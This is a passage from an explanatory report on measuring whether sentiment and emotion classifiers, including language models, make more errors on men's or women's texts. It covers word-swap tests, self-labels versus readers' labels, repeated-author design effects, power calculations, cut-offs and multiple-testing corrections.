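The male persona made the model more likely to answer "anger", both when that was correct and when it wasn't, and the female persona did the same for "sadness". The wrong answers are real errors, but they don't measure the error gap between female and male authors. The model judged the same events under both personas, so any difference must come from the instruction, not from how women and men write.

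Smirnov and colleagues gave their classifiers no information about gender, so they suggest that the gap they found is a lower bound. The persona results give some reason to doubt this. Telling a model that the author is a man might make it more likely to detect his anger, which would narrow the gap for that emotion.

The persona instructions also encourage stereotyping. One tells the model that it is "critical" to stay true to the characteristics of its role. The effect may be much weaker when gender is only a detail in a description. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues made female, male and gender-neutral versions of 1,000 captions describing people in photographs, then asked six models, including GPT-5 mini, to pick the person's likely emotions from a list of 26.

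Herbert and colleagues found little evidence of gender bias in these models, although they conclude that three of them show it for at least one emotion. They compared the female and male versions of the captions in 155 tests, one for nearly every combination of model and emotion. Only four tests had a *P* value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about eight. The study does not rule out bias, however, because it compared the total number of times a model chose each emotion, not the two versions of each caption, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

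They also tried to remove bias from one of the models, Mistral, by fine-tuning it on captions whose labels stayed the same when the gender changed. No significant differences remained, but the model now gave about 21 labels per caption instead of 3 and never chose anger. Assigning most of the listed labels to every caption makes the results for women and men similar, but the model is then of little use for recognizing emotions.

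### Swapping words in real posts

Yeganegi, Hassani and Komendantova (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Bias in Social Media Sentiment Analysis*, use word swaps to adjust a tool's scores as well as to test it. Their method takes a text and creates two more versions, one with each gendered word replaced by its counterpart and one with neutral words. If the tool scores the three versions *o* (original), *r* (reversed) and *n* (neutral), then:

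- adjusted score = (*o* + *r* + *n*) / 3
- bias index = |*o* − *n*| + |*r* − *n*|

The adjusted score is the same whether the original post mentioned a wife or a husband, because the average includes both versions. The index is harder to interpret. The researchers tested SentimentR, a word-list tool, on short sentences about an earthquake:

| "My … is in an earthquake" | Female | Male | Neutral | Bias index |
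|---|---|---|---|---|
| wife / husband / spouse | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| daughter / son / child | 0.04 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

SentimentR gives "wife" and "husband" the same score but scores "spouse" differently, so this set has the higher index. The second set has half the index, although it is the only one of the two where the score depends on gender. An index of zero means that the gendered words make no difference, but a high index may just reflect an unusual score for the neutral word.

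Yeganegi and colleagues then applied the method to 10,053 X posts from the morning after the 2023 Morocco earthquake. Only 137 contained gendered words, not counting names. The researchers judged bias to be low in all five tools they tested. VADER showed almost none, but it labelled all 137 posts neutral, and they point out that a tool that does this is not accurate.

The adjustment cannot correct unequal errors by author gender. A post with no gendered words has three identical versions, so its score stays the same. If a tool misses the distress in a man's post because he expressed it indirectly, it will miss the distress in all three versions.

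### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

Suppose a lonely woman writes "I feel so alone tonight" and an equally lonely man writes "Nobody texted back again". Neither post contains a gendered word. A classifier that ignores gendered words would pass any word-swap test, but it could still detect the loneliness in the first post and label the second neutral. If men write posts like the second more often than women do, the classifier will miss men's emotions more often.

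This happens with VADER. The earthquake sentences contained 21 words for partners and relatives, and VADER rated every sentence as entirely neutral. VADER adds up the scores of listed words, so none of the 21 can have a score of its own, and swapping "wife" for "husband" will not change its rating of other sentences either. Yet on TalkLife, its valence error was significantly higher for men on both positive and negative posts.

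Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, showed the same thing in a controlled experiment. They trained a simple model to predict people's occupations from the words in nearly 400,000 online biographies, then set the weight of every explicitly gendered word to zero, so that swapping those words had no effect on its predictions. The true positive rate still differed between women and men for most of the 28 occupations, because other words in the biographies also differed by gender. Such words are common. For example, Dinan and colleagues found that "happily" and "emotionally" were among the adverbs most over-represented in Wikipedia biographies of women, and neither would appear on a list of gendered words to swap.

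The two measures can even differ in direction. When Chen and colleagues trained a BERT model to detect toxic comments, its detection rate was 2.8 percentage points lower for toxic comments mentioning women than for those mentioning men. But replacing male words with female ones raised the detection rate by 2.3 points on average. Adding gender-swapped copies of the comments to the training data almost eliminated the second difference but left the first nearly unchanged, which shows that a developer can fix one kind of bias without fixing the other. These experiments concern the gender of the person described and do not involve sentiment, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the gap between authors.

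A classifier can also fail a word-swap test but have the same error rates for female and male authors. This would happen if it rated any text mentioning a woman as slightly sadder, but women and men mentioned women equally often and otherwise wrote alike.

How much a failed test could affect error rates depends partly on how often people use gendered words. In the earthquake data, 1.4% of posts contained them. If that share were the same for women and men, a classifier's sensitivity to those words could change either group's error rate by at most 1.4 percentage points. The limit would be higher on a platform like TalkLife if people there write more about their partners and parents.

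## Whose judgement decides what a post really expressed?

Counting a classifier's errors requires a correct label for each text. For TalkLife posts, that label came from the author's mood tag, and for TripAdvisor reviews, from the author's star rating. Most benchmarks use third-party labels instead. These sources measure different things, so a classifier's error rates, and the gap in those rates between women and men, depend on which source a researcher treats as correct.

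### What each kind of label measures

| Source of the answer | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-label | The emotion the author felt or meant to express | The author picks the wrong tag, or the feeling leaves no trace in the text |
| Star rating | The author's overall verdict on a product or place | A four-star review may consist mostly of complaints |
| Third-party label | The emotion someone else perceives in the text | The reader lacks context that the author has |

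*Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) describes someone who wrote "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt". Most readers took the writer to be sad, but the writer had felt proud. A classifier that labels the sentence negative would agree with most readers but misread what the writer felt.

Even authors' own labels depend on what they are asked. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 posts with images from 1,101 people, who labelled both the emotion they had felt during an event and the emotion they had expressed in their post about it. The main emotion differed between the two labels in about 10% of posts, from 2% of those expressing joy to 15% of those expressing disgust. A TalkLife tag reports the author's mood, so it is closer to felt emotion than to expressed emotion.

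Whose judgement to use depends on the purpose. Someone studying how posts affect their audience needs to know what emotion readers perceive, and a company may care most about the overall verdict. A support service needs to know who is in distress, whether or not other readers can tell.

Third-party labels can also hide an error gap. Suppose readers overlook the sadness in 20% of women's sad posts and 30% of men's, and a classifier always gives the same label as the readers. The classifier makes no errors when scored against the readers' labels, but it misses 20% of women's sad posts and 30% of men's when scored against self-labels, a gap of 10 percentage points.

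### How well outsiders recover the author's label

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the emotion labels authors gave their own posts with labels from other people and from language models. The participants, 123 social media users in the United States, submitted screenshots of 729 of their own recent posts. Of these posts, 44% contained only text and the rest also had images. For each post, participants selected every emotion they believed it expressed from 28 categories, including "neutral".

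Six other people then labelled each post using the same list. Three shared the author's age group, gender and racial group, and three differed from the author on at least two of these. Five language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 1.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) labelled the same screenshots.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Depending on the emotion, kappa between the authors' labels and the majority vote of the annotators or models ranged from 0 to 0.45. The other scores, averaged over the categories, were also low:

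| Who labelled the posts | Precision | True positive rate | F1, 28 categories | F1, 7 broad categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The models did better than people because they found more of the emotions that authors had selected, at about the same precision. With 28 categories, some mistakes are trivial, such as choosing "joy" when the author chose "excitement". But the F1 scores stayed near 0.5 when Li and colleagues merged the categories into seven broad ones, so many of the mistakes were larger.

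Some posts gave readers few clues to what the author felt. One author introduced a pet dove by name and species, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Other authors chose "neutral" for posts that contained emotional language.

Individual annotators did only slightly better with authors who shared their demographics, averaging an F1 of 0.30 compared with 0.28 for other authors, though the difference was statistically significant. Because the similar annotators matched the author on all three traits, we can't tell whether gender contributed. Li and colleagues also had too few posts to analyse particular demographic groups, so their results don't provide an error gap between women and men.

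Giving the language models the author's age group, gender and race had a very small effect on F1. The change was statistically significant (*P* = 0.0095), but the median stayed at 0.4. The test compares scores post by post, so it can detect a consistent shift that is too small to matter in practice. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may recover more of what authors felt, but no model can detect a feeling that the author left out of the post.

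### Observers agree with one another more than with the author

Agreement among annotators shows only that they read a text in the same way, though researchers often treat it as a sign that the labels are right. In Bagdon and colleagues' data, readers' labels had an F1 of 0.57 when compared with one another but 0.47 when compared with the author's. Taking the majority vote of three readers raised the F1 against the author's labels only to 0.48. If the readers had made unrelated mistakes, voting should have removed more of them.

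Much of the readers' difficulty came from not knowing what had happened to the author. Bagdon and colleagues asked readers to describe the event behind each post and compared their descriptions with the author's own. F1 was 0.61 for the quarter of descriptions closest to the author's and 0.34 for the quarter furthest away.

A customer-service experiment found a larger difference. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, had 179 people, three-quarters of them women, chat with a person whom most believed to be a chatbot. Participants later labelled the emotions in their first conversation, and three observers labelled the same messages. Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 among the observers but about 0.21 between participants and observers.

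Participants often reported relief, fear or admiration that observers had missed, while observers often saw "desire" where participants reported none. Some of this disagreement may be about what a label means. For example, a customer who asks for a refund might not call the request an emotion. The figure of 0.21 therefore doesn't show that observers misunderstood four out of five messages.

Models that learn from observers' labels have similar trouble with self-reports. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech and tested them on other recordings. Two of the models used only transcripts to predict how negative or positive speakers felt in a set of unscripted monologues. They scored 0.62 and 0.64 against observers' ratings but about 0.3 against the speakers' own ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.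 The comparison is rough, because observers rated short segments while speakers rated whole monologues.

The models could hardly predict how calm or excited these speakers said they felt. They did much better on negative and positive feeling when the content mattered personally to the speaker, with the best scores between 0.6 and 0.8. A language model estimated how much the content mattered, so people still need to confirm this pattern.

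Training on writers' own emotion tags doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), a model trained this way still had a 36% higher F1 against readers' labels than against writers' labels, although differences in how often each label occurred may account for some of this. A likely reason is that a model can learn only the part of a feeling that appears in the text, which is also all that a reader sees.

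### Readers made more errors on men's texts

None of these comparisons separates women's texts from men's, but Smirnov and colleagues did so using enISEAR, a collection of 1,001 short English descriptions of emotional events, 423 by men and 578 by women. The collection comes from *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* (Troiano, Padó and Klinger, 2019). Troiano and colleagues gave each writer one of seven emotions and asked for an event that had caused it. They then removed the emotion word and asked five readers per text to choose which of the seven the writer had most likely felt.

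| How Smirnov and colleagues counted errors | Men's texts | Women's texts | Error gap | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 5,005 labels separately | 27.8% | 23.6% | 4.2 points | 0.001 |
| One majority label for each of the 1,001 texts | 23.4% | 18.2% | 5.2 points | 0.047 |

The first *P* value overstates the certainty because five readings of one text are not independent. When each text is counted once, the result is only just significant. A 95% confidence interval for the 5.2-point gap runs from about 0 to 10 points.

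Differences in which emotions women and men wrote about don't explain the gap. Readers misidentified joy less than 1% of the time and shame more than half the time, so writing more about shame would raise a gender's error rate. Troiano and colleagues report how many descriptions of each emotion women and men wrote. With those counts, if readers had been equally accurate for both genders on every emotion, the error rates would have been 24.9% for men and 25.7% for women, a slight difference in the opposite direction from the observed gap.

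The enISEAR errors differ from those on TalkLife, however. Six of the seven enISEAR emotions are negative, and readers often mistook shame for guilt or disgust for anger. The TalkLife test checked only sentiment, so it would have counted these mistakes as correct. The enISEAR result therefore suggests that readers are worse at naming the emotion in men's texts, not that they mistake men's negative emotions for positive ones.

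### What this suggests about training labels

Smirnov and colleagues suspect that such mistakes in training labels contribute to the classifiers' gap. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) showed in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* that forcing a classifier to treat groups equally can make it both less accurate and less fair if the training labels are wrong more often for one group and the developer ignores the difference.

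But the enISEAR comparison doesn't prove that annotators cause the gap. Its readers did not label the classifiers' training data. If men's texts contain fewer clues, readers and classifiers will both do worse on them, without either causing the other's mistakes.

LEIA, VADER and the NRC lexicon never learned from third-party labels of posts, yet they also had higher valence errors for men on TalkLife. LEIA was trained on 6.3 million posts from Vent, another platform where authors tag their own emotions (Aroyehun, Malik and colleagues, 2023). VADER and the NRC lexicon rely on people's judgements of single words.

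Mislabelled training posts therefore can't be the whole explanation, although they could widen the gap in other classifiers. Researchers could test this by training the same model twice on the same posts, once with self-labels and once with readers' labels, and comparing the gaps.

### Could wrong self-labels produce a gap?

Authors may also mislabel their own posts, by tapping the wrong tag or choosing one ironically. Members of Li and colleagues' team checked the authors' labels and judged that 9.2% clearly did not match the post. They kept these labels in the analysis because a label that looks implausible may still accurately reflect what the author felt.

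Wrong labels in test data can distort a comparison between groups even when the classifier stays the same. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) reversed some test labels at random and measured each model again. The results changed more for smaller groups. In real data, though, one group's labels may be wrong more often than another's.

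To see what this could do, suppose every post is truly positive or negative. The classifier is wrong about a share *e* of the posts, and authors choose the wrong one of two tags for a share *n*, independently of the classifier's mistakes. A researcher who trusts the tags will record an error whenever the tag and the classifier disagree, which happens when exactly one of them is wrong:

apparent error = *e*(1 − *n*) + *n*(1 − *e*) = *e* + *n* − 2*en*

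If the classifier and the author's tag are both wrong, they agree, and the researcher counts the classifier's answer as correct. In a hypothetical case, the classifier is wrong about 20% of women's posts and 20% of men's, but men choose the wrong tag twice as often as women.

| | True error *e* | Wrong tags *n* | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20% | 5% | 20 + 5 − 2 = 23% |
| Men | 20% | 10% | 20 + 10 − 4 = 26% |

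The researcher would find a gap of 3 points although the classifier is equally accurate for both groups. The wrong tags produce this gap only because they are more common in one group than in the other. If 10% of the tags in each group were wrong, the errors would shrink a real gap, for example from 5 points to 4.

If the classifier's true error rate, *e*, is the same for both groups, the apparent gap equals the difference in their rates of wrong tags multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. If *e* is 20%, men's tags would have to be wrong about 17 percentage points more often than women's to produce a 10-point gap. That seems unlikely for valence errors on TalkLife, where only a tag of the opposite sentiment matters.

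The objection is stronger for salience errors. Someone with no feeling to report might choose "Happy" to fill in the field. If a classifier then correctly calls the post neutral, the researcher will count a missed emotion. Suppose 5% of women's tagged posts and 10% of men's are tagged this way, and the classifier calls all of these neutral, along with 20% of each group's emotional posts. The apparent rate of missed emotion is 5 + 0.2 × 95 = 24% for women and 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 28% for men. The TalkLife gap was wider for salience errors than for valence errors, so careless tagging could account for part of it.

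The formula assumes that authors and classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If their mistakes are related, wrong tags could also conceal a gap. A student might write "Can't wait for tomorrow's exam" and ironically tag it "Excited", and a classifier might take both the text and the mood to be positive. The classifier would then agree with the wrong tag, and its error would not be counted. In the extreme case, the classifier is wrong about every post with a wrong tag. The apparent errors in the example then fall to 20 − 5 = 15% for women and 20 − 10 = 10% for men, and the classifier seems to do worse on women's posts.

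### Data that could rule this out

The most direct check is to ask authors to label the same posts twice. If each answer is independently wrong at rate *n*, the two answers will differ for a share 2*n*(1 − *n*) of posts. In the first example, that is 9.5% for women and 18% for men. A study could detect this difference with about 500 posts from each gender, each by a different author. People might remember and repeat their first answer, so the second request should come after a delay, but before they forget how they felt.

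Researchers can also assign the emotion before the author writes, as Troiano and colleagues did. The author then has no tag to choose, so careless tagging can't explain why readers made more errors on the men's descriptions. Classifiers could be tested on such texts too, but measuring a gap of a few points precisely would take a larger collection than enISEAR.

Another option is to use only posts where several readers agree with the author's tag, since few of those tags are likely to be wrong. A gap that remained in these posts would be hard to attribute to wrong tags. If the gap disappeared, the result would be ambiguous, because this selection removes posts whose authors expressed themselves indirectly as well as posts with wrong tags.

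The TalkLife results allow a partial test. Rearranging the formula gives 1 − 2 × apparent error = (1 − 2*e*)(1 − 2*n*). If a classifier has the same true error for women and men, dividing the men's value by the women's cancels *e* and leaves a ratio that depends only on the wrong tags. In the first example, the ratio is 0.48 / 0.54, or about 0.89.

Every classifier tested on the same posts should then give the same ratio, however accurate it is. LEIA and SiEBERT suit this test because they have no neutral label, and Smirnov and colleagues have published the models' predictions. If the ratios differed by more than chance, independent tagging mistakes could not be the only cause of the gap. Equal ratios would not settle whether they were, because two classifiers can share a real bias.

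## How should a test for unequal errors be designed and analysed?

Even with reliable labels and recorded gender, a researcher makes many choices that affect the measured gap, such as which errors to count, where "neutral" begins and how to treat someone who wrote hundreds of posts. A researcher who makes these choices after seeing the results may, without meaning to, favour the ones that give the most striking answer.

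### A protocol

1. State the hypothesis and choose one main error measure before running any classifier. Valence, salience and total error can show different gaps, so someone who picks among them afterwards has three chances of finding one.
2. Fix everything that turns a post into a label: the model version, the cut-offs, the rules for converting labels and the full prompt. Decide also how to count replies that contain no valid label, because dropping them could remove more posts by one gender.
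3. Compare posts that have the same true label. Otherwise a difference in what women and men feel can look like a difference in error.
4. Set the largest gap that would count as negligible. Without this margin, the study can't conclude that a classifier treats women and men alike.
5. Calculate how many posts and how many authors the test needs.
6. Choose an analysis that allows for several posts by one person.
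7. Report both error rates for each type of error and each emotion, and give the gap with a confidence interval. An average can hide gaps in opposite directions.
8. Correct for every comparison, including those that found nothing.

Smirnov and colleagues registered their plan on the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research plans and data. They report that the plan fixed the length limits for posts, the three levels of analysis and the thresholds for significance.

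### Comparing like with like

"Negative" is too broad a label for step 3. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of angry posts and 40% of lonely posts, regardless of the author's gender. If 70% of women's negative posts are lonely and 30% are angry, it misses 31% of them. If men's negative posts have the opposite mix, it misses 19%. The 12-point difference comes entirely from the mix of emotions.

Thelwall avoided this problem by sampling equal numbers of reviews at each rating. To keep all the data, a researcher can instead calculate the error rate for each emotion and average the rates using the same weights for both genders. Weighting the emotions equally gives 25% for both genders in the example. The TalkLife results for single mood tags are similarly protected, but the results for "positive" and "negative" depend on each gender's mix of tags.

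The choice between a difference and a ratio can also change which system appears more unequal. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, compared the two measures using published results for face recognition systems. On Asian faces, one system had error rates of 35.0% for women and 20.2% for men, and another had 10.0% and 3.2%. The first system has the larger difference (14.8 percentage points against 6.8), but the second has the larger ratio (3.1 against 1.7). Reporting both error rates lets readers calculate either measure.

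### The chi-squared test and the bootstrap

Suppose a classifier is wrong about 250 of 1,000 posts by women and 290 of 1,000 by men. If the two error rates were really equal, we would expect about 270 errors and 730 correct answers in each group. The chi-squared test takes the difference between each actual count and the expected one, squares it, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

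χ² = 20²/270 + 20²/270 + 20²/730 + 20²/730 ≈ 4.1

Chance would produce a value at least this large in about 4% of samples, so *P* is about 0.04. The threshold of 0.001 that Smirnov and colleagues set for the two sentiments requires a χ² of about 10.8. With ten times as many posts and the same error rates, χ² would be 41, well above that requirement, although the gap would still be 4 points.

Smirnov and colleagues used a bootstrap to find a 95% confidence interval for the relative difference between the error rates. A basic bootstrap repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the original posts, allowing the same post to come up more than once, and recalculates the difference each time. Smirnov and colleagues resampled 10,000 times. In the simplest version, the interval contains the middle 95% of the recalculated differences.

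Researchers can also use the interval to conclude that a gap is negligible. Suppose they set the margin at 2 percentage points in either direction. If the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.7 to 1.7, it lies inside the margin, and they can rule out a gap of 2 points or more at the 5% level. If it runs from −4 to 5, the gap is not significant, but it could still be large. The margin should depend on how the classifier will be used. If it misses 25% of women's emotional posts and 27% of men's, the count for men will be about 3% too low compared with the count for women. That may be tolerable in a survey of public mood but not in a study looking for a 3% change.

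### Several posts by the same person

The chi-squared test treats posts as independent, but TalkLife's users wrote an average of 11.7 posts each. If a classifier misclassifies one post because of its writer's dry humour, it will probably make the same mistake on that person's other posts, so their tenth post adds less information than a post by someone new. Smirnov and colleagues describe no adjustment for this in either the test or the bootstrap.

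Medical researchers face the same problem when they assign whole clinics, rather than individual patients, to a treatment. They measure the resemblance within a clinic with the intraclass correlation, ρ. For classification errors, ρ is 0 if one person's posts are no more alike than posts by different people, and 1 if the classifier is either always right or always wrong about a given person. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the factor by which this resemblance increases the sample a study needs:

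design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of posts per person. With *m* = 11.7 and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is about 1.5. TalkLife's 1.7 million posts would then be equivalent to about 1.1 million independent ones, and the confidence intervals should be about 24% wider.

The correlation of 0.05 is only an assumption. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intraclass correlations are between 0 and 0.20, although that guide is about groups of students. At 0.20, the design effect for TalkLife would be 3.1.

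Heavy users make it larger still. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 900 write 3 posts each and 100 write 90 each. The average is still 11.7 posts per person, but most of the posts come from the heavy users, and the author of a typical post has written far more than 11.7. When people write different numbers of posts, *m* in the formula becomes

*m* = average posts per person × (1 + *CV*²)

where *CV* is the standard deviation of the number of posts per person divided by the average. In this example *CV* is 2.2, *m* is about 70, and the design effect rises from 1.5 to 4.4. *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials*, a review of the statistical literature, cites several papers in which unequal sizes had little effect on yes-or-no outcomes when *CV* was below 0.3, but notes that the effect could be appreciable when *CV* was large.

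A similar problem arises in tests of language models when several questions refer to one passage. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average score) on one reading test, which implies a design effect of about 9, but multiplied it by only 1.1 on another. The adjustment is therefore hard to guess and has to be estimated from the data.

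### Ways to allow for repeated authors

The simplest remedy, used by Thelwall, is to take at most one text per person. An ordinary chi-squared test then works, but sampling this way would discard 91% of the posts on TalkLife. It also changes the question slightly, because every author counts equally, whereas in an analysis of all posts someone with 500 posts counts 500 times as much as someone with one. If the two analyses disagree, a few prolific authors may be responsible for the gap.

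Another option is to bootstrap authors instead of posts, which means drawing authors at random, taking all their posts, and recalculating the gap. This uses all the data, allows for heavy users, and works for a difference, a ratio or the bias attribution factor. Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, tested bootstrap methods on Facebook data using artificial experiments in which the treatment had no effect on average. They found that allowing for repeated users was often enough to bring the false positive rate to a reasonable level.

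A bootstrap with 10,000 resamples can't show whether *P* is below the TalkLife threshold of 0.0000625 for mood tags, because the smallest nonzero share of resamples is 0.0001. The researcher can instead divide the gap by the standard deviation of the resampled gaps and look up the result in a normal distribution.

A mixed-effects logistic model describes the dependence explicitly:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × man + *u*

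Here *p* is the probability of an error on a post, "man" is 1 for a man's post and 0 for a woman's, and *u* is a separate adjustment for each author, assumed to follow a normal distribution. The model can include other properties of a post, such as its mood tag. Because *b* compares the odds of an error for a man and a woman with the same *u*, the researcher must convert it to get the percentage-point gap between women and men as groups. Bakshy and Eckles also warn that such models scale poorly to large datasets and require assumptions that are probably wrong.

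To test a single gap on TalkLife, resampling authors seems the best choice, with an analysis of one post per author as a check. The mixed-effects model is more useful for studying several influences on error at once.

Shuffling the genders is a good way to test any method of analysis. The computer reassigns "woman" and "man" at random among the authors, keeping each person's posts together, and repeats the analysis many times. Any gap is then due to chance, so about 5% of the results should have a *P* value below 0.05. If 20% do, the analysis produces too many false positives.

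### Which published conclusions could change

Allowing for repeated authors is unlikely to change the overall direction of the TalkLife gap. Even if heavy users left the equivalent of only 50,000 independent posts per gender, a test at the 0.001 level would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 1.1 percentage points when error rates are near 25%. Thelwall also found lower accuracy for men in data with only one review per person. Allowing for repeated authors also could not turn a non-significant result into evidence of higher error rates for women, unless posts by the same author were less alike than posts by different people.

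The count of 115 significant results out of 144 for single mood tags is less secure. A result that only just met the threshold of 0.0000625 would have a *P* value of about 0.001 with a design effect of 1.5, and about 0.06 with a design effect of 4.4. The true design effects may be smaller, because people write fewer posts with any one tag than with all 16 together. The finding that the bias attribution factor exceeded 10% in 48% of combinations is also uncertain. Repeated authors make these estimates noisier without systematically raising or lowering them, so some may be above or below 10% by chance.

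The finding that human readers made more errors on men's texts is the one most at risk, because its *P* value of 0.001 assumes that the five labels of each text are independent. Troiano and colleagues published how many texts received zero, one, two or more correct labels, and these counts imply a correlation of about 0.45 between labels of the same text. The design effect is therefore about 2.8, which raises the *P* value to just under 0.05, close to the 0.047 that Smirnov and colleagues obtained with one majority label per text.

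Even the *P* value of 0.047 is based on the assumption that a different person wrote each text. Troiano and colleagues report the number of texts by women and men, but not the number of writers. If each writer had contributed two texts, with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the *P* value would rise to about 0.053. The difference between readers' errors on women's and men's texts therefore needs to be confirmed in a larger sample.

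### How many posts a test needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size. To calculate the number of independent posts needed from each gender, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the error rates:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value of *z*₁ depends on the significance threshold and is 1.96 for the usual 5% level. The value of *z*₂ depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80%. To distinguish an error rate of 25% from one of 27%, a study needs

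*n* = 2.8² × (0.1875 + 0.1971) / 0.02² ≈ 7,500

Stricter thresholds require more posts:

| Error rates to distinguish | *P* < 0.05 | *P* < 0.001 | *P* < 0.0000625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 27% | 7,500 | 16,400 | 22,600 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,100 | 2,400 | 3,300 |

These are numbers of posts per gender with the same true label, so a researcher testing each of 16 mood tags needs that many for every tag. Showing that a gap is negligible takes a similar number of posts. If the true gap is zero and the error rate is 25%, a study needs about 8,000 posts per gender for an 80% chance of confirming that the gap is within 2 percentage points.

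If authors contribute several posts, the researcher multiplies these numbers by the design effect. With 11.7 posts per author and a within-author correlation of 0.05, the 7,500 independent posts become about 11,500 per gender, which about 1,000 people of each gender could supply. Collecting more posts from the same people soon adds little. At this correlation, 100 posts by one person provide as much information as about 17 independent posts, and no number of posts by that person can provide more than 20 would.

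With 423 texts by men and 578 by women, the comparison of human readers had 80% power only for gaps of about 7 points or more. If the true gap were the 5.2 points that Smirnov and colleagues observed, a repeat study of the same size would find a significant difference only about half the time.

Some methods require much more data than the formula above, which uses a normal approximation. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) uses Bernstein bounds, which are more cautious, and calculates that a study would need more than 11,903 examples to claim with 95% confidence that a system with an observed 5-point gap is biased. The extra caution is useful for small samples, but a large study of posts can usually rely on the normal approximation.

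### Cut-offs and neutral labels

Many classifiers first produce a score and then convert it to a label, so the gap depends on the cut-off. Suppose a classifier scores 100 negative posts by women and 100 by men from −1 to 1:

| Score | Women's posts | Men's posts |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 or below | 50 | 35 |
| Above −0.5, up to −0.05 | 30 | 45 |
| Above −0.05, below 0.05 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 or above | 10 | 10 |

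With VADER's usual cut-off of −0.05, the classifier labels 80 posts in each group as negative, so there is no gap. A support service that responds only to scores of −0.5 or below would find 50 of the women's posts and 35 of the men's, a gap of 15 points in missed posts. The scores are the same in both cases, so testing at one cut-off doesn't show how the classifier will perform at another.

The width of the neutral band also determines which kind of error appears. Smirnov and colleagues treated scores between 45 and 55 on LIWC's tone scale as neutral. With a wider band, some posts with reversed sentiment would have been labelled neutral instead, and their errors would have counted as salience errors rather than valence errors. Total error includes both kinds, so this shift doesn't affect it, but it still rises when correctly labelled posts fall into the wider band.

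For tools that name emotions, the conversion rules have a similar effect. Under the TalkLife rules, a post that NRC labels "anticipation" counts as neutral. If its author tagged it "Excited", the researchers would record a missed emotion, even though NRC arguably detected the feeling. This would contribute to a gap in error rates if men's excited posts were about future events more often than women's. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis with "anticipation" counted as positive.

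The best safeguard is to report error rates across a range of cut-offs, with one chosen in advance for the main test. The choice of cut-off can greatly change the error rate. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025), a study of tools that detect AI-written text, cites benchmark results in which one detector wrongly flagged 99.3% of human texts at a cut-off of 0.5, but only 0.05% at 0.95. To compare author groups, Li and Wan set each detector's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts.

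A sentiment researcher could do the same by choosing a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of neutral posts by women and men combined. They could then compare both kinds of error by gender. This requires posts whose authors reported no particular feeling, which the TalkLife sample did not include. The researcher should set the cut-off on separate posts so that chance features of the test data don't influence it.

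Large language models usually return a label without a score, so the prompt takes the place of a cut-off. Offering "neutral" as an answer, or defining it differently, may change how often a model returns it. If a model's answer varies between runs, Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results for that question. This reduces noise, but the repeated answers don't count as additional posts.

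### Many tests on the same posts

Dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, known as the Bonferroni correction, limits the chance of even one false positive, however closely the tests are related. Smirnov and colleagues counted the emotions or mood tags, but not the nine models. We can check whether this matters by adding up the thresholds for all 207 comparisons of valence error:

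18 × 0.001 + 45 × 0.0002 + 144 × 0.0000625 = 0.036

If no classifier had a gap, the chance of any significant result would be at most 3.6%, so the correction was strict enough even though it did not count the models. But this limit holds only if the *P* values are accurate, which is why repeated authors are the more serious problem.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest of *k* *P* values with the significance threshold divided by *k*, the next smallest with the threshold divided by *k* − 1, and so on, stopping at the first *P* value that is too large. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which suits exploratory work such as the language-model comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either method to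 every comparison the user runs, not just those the user reports.

No correction can make overlapping tests independent replications. If the men in the sample happened to write unusually cryptic posts, all nine models could misclassify those posts. The 18 comparisons of sentiment therefore cannot be treated as separate coin tosses, which would all land the same way about once in 131,000 attempts. Thelwall's four sets of reviews also overlap, since the set of all hotels includes the three-star and four-star hotels. The 30 repetitions of each experiment used the same reviews, divided in different ways.

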